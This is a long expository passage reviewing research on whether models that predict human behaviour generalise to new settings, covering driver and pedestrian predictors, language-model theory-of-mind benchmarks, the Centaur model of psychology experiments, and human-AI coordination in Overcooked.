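| FJMP | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.419 | 0.259 |
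| AutoBot | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.499 | 0.421 |
| Wayformer | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The predictors trained on American streets ranked the German drivers almost as well as those trained locally, and Wayformer ranked them slightly better. So predictions of whether a driver would yield or enter seem to have transferred far better than predictions of the path.

However, the scores are so close to the maximum that real differences look small. Subtracting the AUC from 1 gives the share of pairs that a predictor ranks the wrong way round. For FJMP this share was 1.0% with local training and 3.4% without it, a larger proportional increase than in its path error. AutoBot's share rose from 1.4% to 2.6% and ADAPT's from 1.0% to 1.6%, while Wayformer's did not rise. Mistakes about who goes first were rare in every version, but clearly more common without local training for three of the four designs.

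Calibration is much worse than ranking, which is possible because a predictor can rank drivers correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives a 52% chance of entering to every driver who then enters, and 48% to every driver who then yields. It ranks every pair correctly, but the true frequencies are 100% and 0%, so its calibration error is 0.48. A predictor could also have an error near 0.5 if it gave nearly every driver a probability close to 1, with only slightly higher values for those who entered. The averages don't show which pattern occurred, although the two would affect a planner differently. A planner that received probabilities near 50% would never commit to a move, while one that received probabilities near 1 would plan for every driver to enter.

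Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because calibration was poor after local training too. Wayformer's calibration error was 0.500 in all three versions, including the fine-tuned one. That figure may be a by-product of how the software turns paths into probabilities.

FJMP had the best local scores for predicting whether a driver would yield or go first, even though its local path predictions were the worst. Schumann and colleagues think this is because it predicts all the road users in a scene together. But FJMP had this advantage only after training on roundabouts. Without that training, it did worse than Wayformer, which predicts each road user separately, at ranking drivers.

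A good ranking may also require very little insight into drivers. Nobody pulls out when the car on the roundabout is five metres from the entry, and almost everybody does when it is on the far side. Speed and distance may be enough to predict most cases, but the experiment did not test a simple rule based on them, so it is unclear how many.

### Predicting who goes first

In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) did include such a rule. They tested predictors on pairs of vehicles in nuScenes whose paths would soon cross or merge, and checked whether the forecasts had the right vehicle going first.

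To read the order from two paths, they follow the line joining the vehicles. As the vehicles pass through a junction, this line turns clockwise if one goes first and anticlockwise if the other does. With $\theta_i$ for the direction of the line at step $i$, the total turn is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} (\theta_{i+1} - \theta_i)$$

and its sign gives the order. The team counted only predictions made while both orders were still possible. To find the moment when the order was settled, they simulated one vehicle speeding up and the other braking, then the reverse, and checked whether each version ended in a collision.

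The learned predictor was AgentFormer, a 2021 network that forecasts all vehicles jointly and here produced five candidate futures. Its most probable forecast had the right order 74.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the constant-velocity rule. This supports the suspicion about the roundabouts, since in most encounters the vehicles' current motion is enough to predict the order.

At least one of AgentFormer's five forecasts showed the right vehicle going first 89.3% of the time. But in 69.8% of the moments when either vehicle could still have gone first, all five forecasts showed the same vehicle going first. Machine-learning researchers call this *mode collapse*. It would undermine a contingency planner, which can prepare only for the futures it is given by the predictor.

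All five forecasts can reasonably predict the same order if one driver has plainly stopped to let the other through, and Hugenholtz and colleagues didn't estimate how likely the omitted orders were. Five forecasts also can't cover every outcome in a busy scene, because even three separate encounters can turn out in eight ways. The clearer failures are the two pairs in which none of the five forecasts had the true order, even just before it was settled. The constant-velocity rule failed in this way once.

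The test had only 41 pairs, so AgentFormer's deficit against the constant-velocity rule is uncertain, but the disagreement with the distance scores is still informative. Counting the best of five joint forecasts, AgentFormer's average error was 2.86 metres and the constant-velocity rule's was 3.64. Someone choosing by that measure would have picked AgentFormer, even though its top forecast was more often wrong about who goes first. AgentFormer had also trained on nuScenes, so none of these errors came from an unfamiliar city.

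### Wanting to cross and crossing

The right answer is harder to define for pedestrians. JAAD and PIE both record whether a person crossed in front of the recording car, and PIE also includes human judgements of intention. Rasouli and Kotseruba explain that PIE averages the answers of judges who watched short clips into a score between 0 and 1. They divide this scale into equal thirds and class the middle third as "unsure".

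The labels for intention and for crossing often differ. *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) lists 519 pedestrians who intended to cross and did, 894 who intended to cross and didn't, and 429 who didn't intend to cross. Only 37% of the 1,413 people who apparently wanted to cross did so in front of the car. Many of the others were presumably waiting for it to pass.

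If a predictor identified these intentions perfectly and assumed that everyone who wanted to cross would do so, it would be right about 519 + 429 = 948 of the 1,842 pedestrians, or 51%. A predictor that always predicted "won't cross" would be right about 72%. A car therefore also has to predict whether the person will act on the intention now, which depends on the traffic, the signals and what the car itself does.

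The intention labels are also observers' opinions, since nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended. *PSI* (2021) collected more detailed opinions by having 9 to 24 annotators watch each of its 196 videos. They judged frame by frame whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car at that moment, and gave reasons that could include social norms. This intention can change within a second or two, unlike the lasting wish to reach the other side that Rasouli and Kotseruba describe. Annotators may also judge a hesitant pedestrian differently depending on whether cars usually stop for pedestrians in the towns they are used to.

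*PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) reported 79% accuracy for its first model of intention. About 77% of the pedestrians in the whole dataset count as intending to cross, so always answering "yes" might have been almost as accurate, although the proportion in the test videos may differ. Adding the estimated intention did improve predictions of where pedestrians would go. The models in the transfer tests that follow predict whether pedestrians actually cross, even where this is called intention.

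### Crossing predictors on another dataset

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022). They trained eleven predictors on one dataset and tested them on another, using PIE, the full JAAD dataset, and the part of JAAD with detailed behaviour labels. In PIE, 28% of pedestrians cross, compared with 19% in full JAAD and 62% in the labelled part. Each predictor received 16 video frames, about half a second, but not the car's speed.

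Every predictor got substantially worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guesses weighted by how often each outcome occurred in the data. The ranking also changed, with general-purpose video networks doing about as well as networks designed for pedestrians. The only successful transfer was from the full JAAD dataset to its own labelled part, which contains the same people.

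Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three copies of a network, one trained on each of the three datasets. For the video network I3D, the average had an AUC of 0.64 on PIE, compared with 0.72 for the copy trained on PIE. On the labelled part of JAAD, the average did slightly better than the copy trained on that data, at 0.62 against 0.56.

The findings on confidence have held up better than the networks. Two predictors that separated crossers from non-crossers about equally well could differ greatly in calibration. On full JAAD, the averaged versions of ResNet50 and PCPA had AUCs of 0.63 and 0.64, but calibration errors of 0.04 and 0.12. The usual accuracy scores don't measure calibration, so they wouldn't show that a car relying on the stated probabilities would be much better off with ResNet50.

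The usual correction also failed to generalise. *Temperature scaling* divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that its probabilities match the outcomes in a validation set. When Gesnouin and colleagues applied it to I3D and tested on the training dataset, the average calibration error was 0.042, the lowest of the six methods they compared. With predictions averaged across the three training sets, the error was 0.085, the second highest. A constant that corrects overconfidence in Toronto may not do so elsewhere. A method that treats the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain showed the opposite pattern, with an error of 0.070 on the training dataset and 0.042 with the averaged predictions.

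Pretraining I3D on sports videos cut its average calibration error from 0.166 to 0.074 in the ordinary test, which suggests that even distantly related data can help. In the mixed test, the error fell only from 0.096 to 0.077.

### Training on both datasets

In *TrajFusionNet+* (September 2026), Landry and Akhloufi found that training a successor to their TrajFusionNet on both datasets together lowered its scores on each. Joint training should have helped if narrow training data caused the failures above. The new network combines the pedestrian's past and predicted path, the video, and a graph of nearby people, vehicles and road areas. On PIE, its AUC fell from 0.91 with separate training to 0.84 with joint training. On full JAAD, it fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

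Part of this fall comes from leaving out the car's speed, which Landry and Akhloufi did in the joint experiment because JAAD gives speed only in rough categories. When they trained on each dataset separately without speed, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.86 on PIE and stayed at 0.86 on JAAD. Losing the speed therefore accounts for most of the fall on PIE, and joint training for only the remaining 0.02. On JAAD, joint training seems to account for the whole loss of 0.08.

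This result is worse for the broad-data view than the one from the pooled driving datasets, where the larger predictors improved or stayed level. Landry and Akhloufi suspect that the networks had overfitted, learning peculiarities of a single dataset. One peculiarity may be which people it includes. Full JAAD has about 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing, according to *TrajFusionNet*, whereas PIE concentrates on people near the road. Distance from the kerb may therefore be enough to rule out most non-crossers in JAAD but not in PIE, so a network trained on both can't rely on it as heavily. When trained on the mixture, one older network classified every pedestrian in JAAD as about to cross.

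TrajFusionNet+ still did better than most of the alternatives, and its joint version got about 88% of cases right on PIE and 89% on JAAD. But that version was trained on both datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do on a third.

### Predicting a crossing four seconds ahead

In November 2026, Vinkestijn and You ran the stricter test in *GLANCE-LT*, training on PIE alone and testing on JAAD. They also predicted crossings further ahead than the one to two seconds typical of most studies. They calculated that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 kilometres per hour.

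They compared existing predictors with a *vision-language model*, a network that takes images and text and answers in words. Theirs receives eight video frames with a red box around the pedestrian, a sentence about the car's speed, and a list of cues to check, such as whether the person is facing the road, waiting at the kerb or near others who are crossing. They fine-tuned it on PIE and used the probability of the answer "yes" as its prediction. TrEP works from the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed, and PVIM adds body pose and the position of the pedestrian relative to the car (AUC, higher is better):

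| Predictor | Tested on | 4 s ahead | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | PIE | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| TrEP | JAAD | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| PVIM | PIE | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| PVIM | JAAD | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Vision-language model | PIE | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Vision-language model | JAAD | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Three and four seconds before the event, TrEP and PVIM did about as well as guessing on JAAD, and they did only a little better closer to it. The vision-language model was the weakest of the three on PIE but kept some of its ability on JAAD.

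Vinkestijn and You attribute this to the cues visible at each stage. Four seconds before the event, 38% of the crossers in PIE were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of the others, but 73% of crossers had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of the others. About 27% of the pedestrians in the PIE test set cross. By Bayes' rule, movement towards the road raises the probability of crossing only to 32%, while a turned head raises it to 42%. People everywhere look before they cross, so a predictor that uses head direction should transfer better.

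The explanation is incomplete, because TrEP had an AUC of 0.83 on PIE at four seconds. If motion towards the road reveals so little that early, TrEP must have used some other regularity, which evidently didn't hold in JAAD. The shortcut view predicts this, and Vinkestijn and You also suspect that TrEP and PVIM overfit PIE.

The vision-language model's lead on JAAD is uncertain too. The four-second test had only 59 cases, about 20 of them crossers, so the standard error of an AUC of 0.63 is roughly 0.08. The true value could easily be near 0.5 or above 0.7. At one second, the model was no better than TrEP. Its results also come from a single training run.

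### What the driver's speed gives away

The car's own speed may be one of the regularities that don't carry over. When Vinkestijn and You removed speed from the vision-language model's input, the AUC on PIE at four seconds fell from 0.78 to 0.70, more than when they removed any other cue. With speed as the only cue, the AUC was 0.75. Removing speed also reduced TrajFusionNet+'s performance on PIE more than any other change tested.

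The car's speed is probably so useful because a person was driving. Drivers slow down for a red light, or when they think somebody is about to step out, so the speed reflects the driver's prediction. A driverless car would slow down because its predictor had predicted a crossing, and if the predictor then used the lower speed as evidence of a crossing, it would be reinforcing its own prediction. Tests on recordings can't reveal this problem because a human driver controls the speed in all of them.

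### Why the roundabout scores are so much higher

Differences between the two tasks help explain why rankings were near-perfect at the German roundabouts but near chance in JAAD. A roundabout predictor receives positions in metres, seen from above, and a car's speed and distance limit what its neighbours can do in the same way in every country. The crossing predictors receive a box around the pedestrian in a video image, whose size and position depend on the camera, and have to predict a decision that the person's movements may not yet show. The evidence that predictions of broad choices transfer is therefore good when current motion largely determines the choice, but weak when the choice depends on what the person is thinking.

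It is weaker evidence about timing, because the large path errors at the roundabouts could mean either that the predictors had cars entering at the wrong moment or only that they misplaced the cars on a curved road.

Confidence was unreliable in both settings, but the remedy differs. If a predictor already ranks drivers correctly, developers could rescale its probabilities using a modest number of local recordings, because they would only have to learn how often the predicted behaviour occurs there at each score. Rescaling cannot help a predictor that ranks pedestrians no better than chance.

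## Whether language models understand people in new situations

A pedestrian's decision to step out can depend on what they know, such as that the lights are about to change, and recordings of movement contain very little information about this. Novels, court reports and online arguments describe what people knew, wanted and wrongly assumed, in many more kinds of situation than any motion dataset covers. Language models learn from such text, so they are a good test of the view that broad training data is enough for a model to generalise. If it is, they should be able to work out what people think and do even when the details of a situation are new.

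### The false-belief task and a transparent bag

The standard test is the *false-belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to study children. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. Someone who tracks only the marble's location will answer "the box".

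Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the early results with language models. In one study, GPT-4 solved about as many newly written tasks of this kind as six-year-olds do. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make a model fail them. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original story, but in many altered ones it still answered as if the character were mistaken. Stories about mislabelled bags usually include a mistaken character, so GPT-3.5 may have learned the shortcut of expecting one.

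A 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann also describe, points to a different cause. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated the physical implications, such as that someone looking at a transparent bag can see its contents. So the models could often reason correctly about the belief once they had the missing fact. An inverse planner fails in the same way if its map leaves out an obstacle. This is only partly reassuring, because real situations don't come with such explanations.

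### Reasoning models on altered stories

Newer models do much better. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude in January 2026. All four are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and Claude also allows users to turn this off. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023 and may be in the training data, so the team wrote new ones on the same principles. Each alteration came with two questions, and full marks required a correct explanation as well as a correct answer (average score, from 0 to 1):

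| Alteration | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled shoe box is see-through | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| The character can't read the road sign | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| A trusted friend has said what is in the box | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| The character filled and labelled the box | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
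| The absent character hears of the move by phone | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A flower goes from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A flower goes from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first five alterations, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of insight into people.

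Almost every model failed the two flower stories. In both, a character called Adu leaves a room, someone moves his flower, and he comes back. The expected answer is that Adu will look in the new place, since the flower is in plain view as he walks in. Claude's reasoning summary described one story as "a classic false belief task" and had Adu look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. The summary also suggests a simpler explanation: the story is similar enough to the classic task that the models give the classic task's answer.

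The expected answers are debatable, though. The story also says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful reader could think the question is about what he thinks before he looks around. The team didn't test people on the stories. According to earlier work cited by Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, adults sometimes fail altered stories too.

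Older benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce give clearer evidence of a habit. On ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, OpenAI's o1-preview was right 100% of the time when the character's belief was false but only 36% of the time when it was true. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. The models' averages, 68% and 59.5%, show almost none of this difference. A model that expects every absent character to be mistaken will do very well on false-belief tests and badly when the character knows what is going on.

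### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues studied the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, as it solved these tasks, and repeated some of the analysis with Gemma-2-27B. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether a character saw a food truck move. They copied the output of one *attention head*, a component that carries information between words, from the model's run on one story into its run on the other, and measured how far its answer shifted. They did this for all 1,920 heads in Qwen to find which ones affected its answers.

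One group of attention heads, in the middle layers, signalled that somebody's belief was out of date, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The team then replaced the beliefs with photographs taken before the truck moved, and with Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Mostly the same middle-layer heads produced the signal in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 between tasks. Adding the signal from the photograph task to a belief story shifted the answer slightly more than adding the signal from other belief stories.

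This is good evidence against pure memorisation of Sally-Anne stories, since nothing in the Python code resembles a Sally-Anne story. A mechanism this general should also work for new characters and objects. But it detects a mismatch between a record and the world, and another part of the model has to determine whether Adu can see the flower. The stories were also very regular, with a single change in each. Sahin and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ExploreToM, that generates more varied sequences of people entering, leaving and passing on news. On ExploreToM stories selected for difficulty, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. It is still unknown whether the same heads matter in those stories.

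### From a belief to a prediction

A driver needs to predict what a pedestrian will do, and knowing what the pedestrian believes is only a step towards that. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) measured how often language models fail to use a person's beliefs to predict their behaviour. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B on four benchmarks. The most revealing was SimpleToM, whose two-sentence stories each involve a fact that a character can't know. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model answers three questions, each with two options: whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, whether the shopper will pay for it or complain, and whether paying was reasonable.

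Llama correctly identified what the character knew in 99.4% of cases, but it correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9% and correctly judged whether that behaviour was reasonable in only 26.2%. Guessing would score 50%. Llama scored lower because it usually chose the answer that would make sense if the shopper knew the milk was sour. GPT-oss-20B judged reasonableness correctly only 3.1% of the time.

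Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues also tried briefly retraining part of the network on a related question and its answer before each test. The score was 37.1% with retraining alone and 69.7% with the reminder added. Much of the ability was therefore available but unused, as with Ullman's transparent bag. But showing Llama the related question and answer as an example, without retraining, raised its score for behaviour to 66.0% and lowered its score for judgement to 14.0%.

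The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. On SimpleToM, the three models were 21 to 72 percentage points better at recognising mental states than at applying them. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the gap was between −1 and 9 points. On DynToM, where mental states change over several scenes, Qwen was 7 points better at the applied questions. Even with a table of everyone's mental states in the prompt, the models scored only 42.2% (Qwen), 22.0% (Llama) and 14.5% (GPT-oss) on DynToM. Guessing among its seven or eight options would score about 13%. These are small models, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones have the same gap. Even the "applied" questions are multiple-choice questions about a story.

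### Acting on what others believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models act instead, in a study from June 2026. They turned the false-belief task round. The model receives a goal, such as that Sally should believe the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box, and has to bring this about by moving people and objects between rooms. It might send Sally out, move the marble, and keep her out. Harder goals combined up to three such beliefs or involved beliefs about beliefs. For each goal the team also wrote an ordinary story with the same outcome and asked questions about it, and a model passed only if it answered all of them correctly. The pass rates for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief follow from the paper's counts:

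| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Four models were about equally good at answering, but only GPT-5 could act as well as it answered. Even GPT-5's success at acting was only loosely related to whether it had answered correctly. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those it had answered incorrectly. A question-and-answer test would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and given little indication of which model could act. The 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag version, scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

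Slater and colleagues placed every goal in five settings, including a hospital, a military base and a wedding reception. Only the names and objects changed, so a general ability should give the same result in each. They found that pass rates varied more across settings for the models than for people, and suggest that models may rely more on verbal associations. The evidence for this is weak, because with 88 false-belief tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a variance of up to about 0.0018 in GPT-5's pass rate, and the observed variance was 0.0017.

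The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, tested something closer to teamwork in May 2026. Several copies of a model control agents in a simulated house, where each agent knows different things, can't enter some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. The team kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so a failure should come from poor coordination and not from trouble with doors or furniture. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agents what the others knew (average success in %):

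| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

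Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where no model completed any task in all three of its attempts. But the program that wrote those tasks worked from examples, and leading models had already failed 90% of them. The low scores for acting are therefore partly due to how the examples were selected. All seven models answered the belief questions better in the hard set than in the standard set, so the hard set's questions were evidently easier. In the standard set, models did not consistently do better at either acting or answering, and both Gemini models did better at acting.

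The individual failures are more informative than the size of the gap. In 37 of the 40 failures the researchers examined, the agents failed to coordinate. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the scores will soon be out of date, but asking a model what its partner knows is still a poor substitute for watching them work together.

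### Centaur and the prediction of real choices

All of these tests have a right answer, but real people often don't choose it, so a model that has to anticipate people must also predict their mistakes. *Centaur* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) is a language model built to predict what people actually choose. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes how Binz's team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what the participant saw, chose and learned on every trial. Centaur was trained to predict only the choices. On participants it had not trained on, it made better predictions than models that researchers had designed for particular experiments.

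Models are usually scored by the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the participants' choices, the measure Jost and colleagues used for motion predictors. Lower scores are better. A model would score 0.5 if it gave every actual choice a probability of about 61%, and 0.8 if it gave each one about 45%.

The bolder claim is that Centaur also predicts behaviour in kinds of experiment it was not trained on. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a larger collection of data from 208,021 participants. On new tasks, fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), a real gain but a small one by the usual conventions.

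Binz and colleagues compared ordinary *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants that developers make from them, using the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Their main finding was that the assistants were consistently worse at predicting what participants did. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions. In the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Training that helps a model find the right answer about Sally may therefore make it slightly worse at predicting a participant who gets the answer wrong. Telling the models details such as a participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict unfamiliar individuals from a description.

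### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Predicting a person's choices one at a time can be easy. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines for 100 trials. Machine A pays out more often until trial 50, when the odds reverse, and the participant switches to B at trial 56. A rule that predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the rule plays the game itself, starting with A, it will choose A on every trial. Similarly, the constant-velocity rule for pedestrians can predict the next step well, but it never generates a change in speed or direction.

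Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues used this distinction to evaluate Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). They had it predict choices one at a time and then play whole games alone, with its own earlier choices in the prompt. In a game like the one above, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama-3.1-70B, but when it played, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's play was closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data came from a simple learning model rather than from people, which weakens this part of the test.

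The second game, the *horizon task*, did use human data. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have many choices left, because they have time to benefit from what they learn. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the game itself, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left.

The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was outside Centaur's training. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and must notice from the feedback when the rule changes. A model designed for this task predicted people's choices better than Centaur and played more like people. Centaur kept following old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

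The specialised model had an advantage here, since its designers built it for card sorting and the team fitted it to data from the task. It is the equivalent of a locally trained predictor at the German roundabouts. Losing to it doesn't mean that Centaur's training was useless for new tasks, and the result is compatible with the modest gain that Binz and colleagues measured. But it does contradict the hope that one broadly trained model can already replace a purpose-built one. The specialised models also show how much a small built-in assumption can do. The one for the slot machines updates its estimate $V$ of a machine's value after each reward $r$ by

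$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, two failures in a row lower an estimate of 0.8 to 0.4 and then 0.2, so the model soon tries the other machine, even if it has never encountered a reversal before.

### Smaller models and unfamiliar experiments

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet tested how much of Centaur's performance depends on its size. They fine-tuned fourteen models from the Qwen3, Llama-3, SmolLM and OLMo families, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same 160 experiments as Centaur. Size hardly affected scores on new participants in familiar experiments. Their eight main models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, while their reproduction of Centaur, which has at least five times as many parameters as any of them, scored 0.524.

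On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models scored from 0.788 to 1.033, which correspond to probabilities of about 45% and 36% for the actual choice. The larger models were clearly better. The scaling curves for motion predictors come from familiar settings, so they would not show a difference like this.

All fourteen fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. This doesn't mean that fine-tuning harmed them, because most of the fourteen are much smaller than Qwen3-14B. The results suggest that a model's ability to predict people in a new experiment comes largely from its original training on text, and that 160 experiments add only a narrow range of situations. That supports the broad-data view, provided "broad" means many kinds of situation. Oh and Gobet found diminishing returns from adding participants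 to the same experiments, but they didn't vary the number of experiments.

They also tested whether such models rely on shortcuts. Critics had found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy in a few experiments when its prompt contained only the participant's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured the share of learned information that remained. For an experiment with $k$ possible responses, this is

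$$R = \frac{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

The share is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. It was 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when the team also replaced the details of what participants saw and learned with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and it was −0.26 when the model was given only the earlier choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models do use the content of the experiment.

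They are probably right that earlier choices aren't enough, but the figures below zero need another explanation. A model that has only lost information should perform closer to chance. It does worse than chance only if it is confidently wrong, most likely because its training included no prompts with the details blanked out. The motion predictors had a similar problem when researchers removed the other cars from their streets. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar form of the prompts.

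### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object to calling Centaur a model of human cognition, mainly because it doesn't specify any mechanism. Established theories of cognition rule out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict such results just as well if they were in its training data. This matters for generalisation because a theory that excludes certain behaviour makes predictions about experiments nobody has run yet. Oh and Gobet largely agree. They recommend the fine-tuned models only for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable in experiments like those in the training data, so that psychologists can see where their theories fall short.

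Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, go further and argue that Centaur performs only one task. People gamble in a gambling experiment and remember things in a memory experiment, but Centaur always continues a story about an experiment. They define a model as general only if it does well on tasks that differ in structure, so they count the 160 experiments as one task.

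This argument depends on the definition and doesn't help to predict where Centaur will fail. By the same reasoning, a trajectory predictor performs one task whether it forecasts pedestrians or motorway traffic, yet transfer between the two is poor. A practical point in both papers seems more important. Centaur can only capture behaviour that can be conveyed in text, whereas many of the original participants looked at pictures or responded under time pressure. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given people the text versions that Centaur receives. Testing people on these versions would show how much of the original behaviour depended on things the transcripts leave out.

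## Whether systems can work with unfamiliar people in unfamiliar places

A household robot would have to predict what a person will choose next and also work beside them, often in a home it has never been in. Researchers study this problem mainly with a cooking game, in which they can control both the partner and the surroundings. Driverless cars provide a far larger test with real people, but the results are harder to interpret.

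### Agents that have only worked with themselves

In the video game Overcooked, players share a kitchen and earn points together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily get in each other's way, in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions across the counter is better than carrying them round it.

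Developers often train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which an agent learns by trial and error with a copy of itself as the other player. Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft without having played against people before. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success doesn't carry over to teamwork. In a competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example, the agent picks a move that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In a cooperative game, the agent assumes its partner will reply perfectly, so it picks a move that could earn 8 points and gets only 1 when the human errs.

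Self-play agents also settle on private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, a pair of agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A copy of the agent understands this convention, but a human partner would not.

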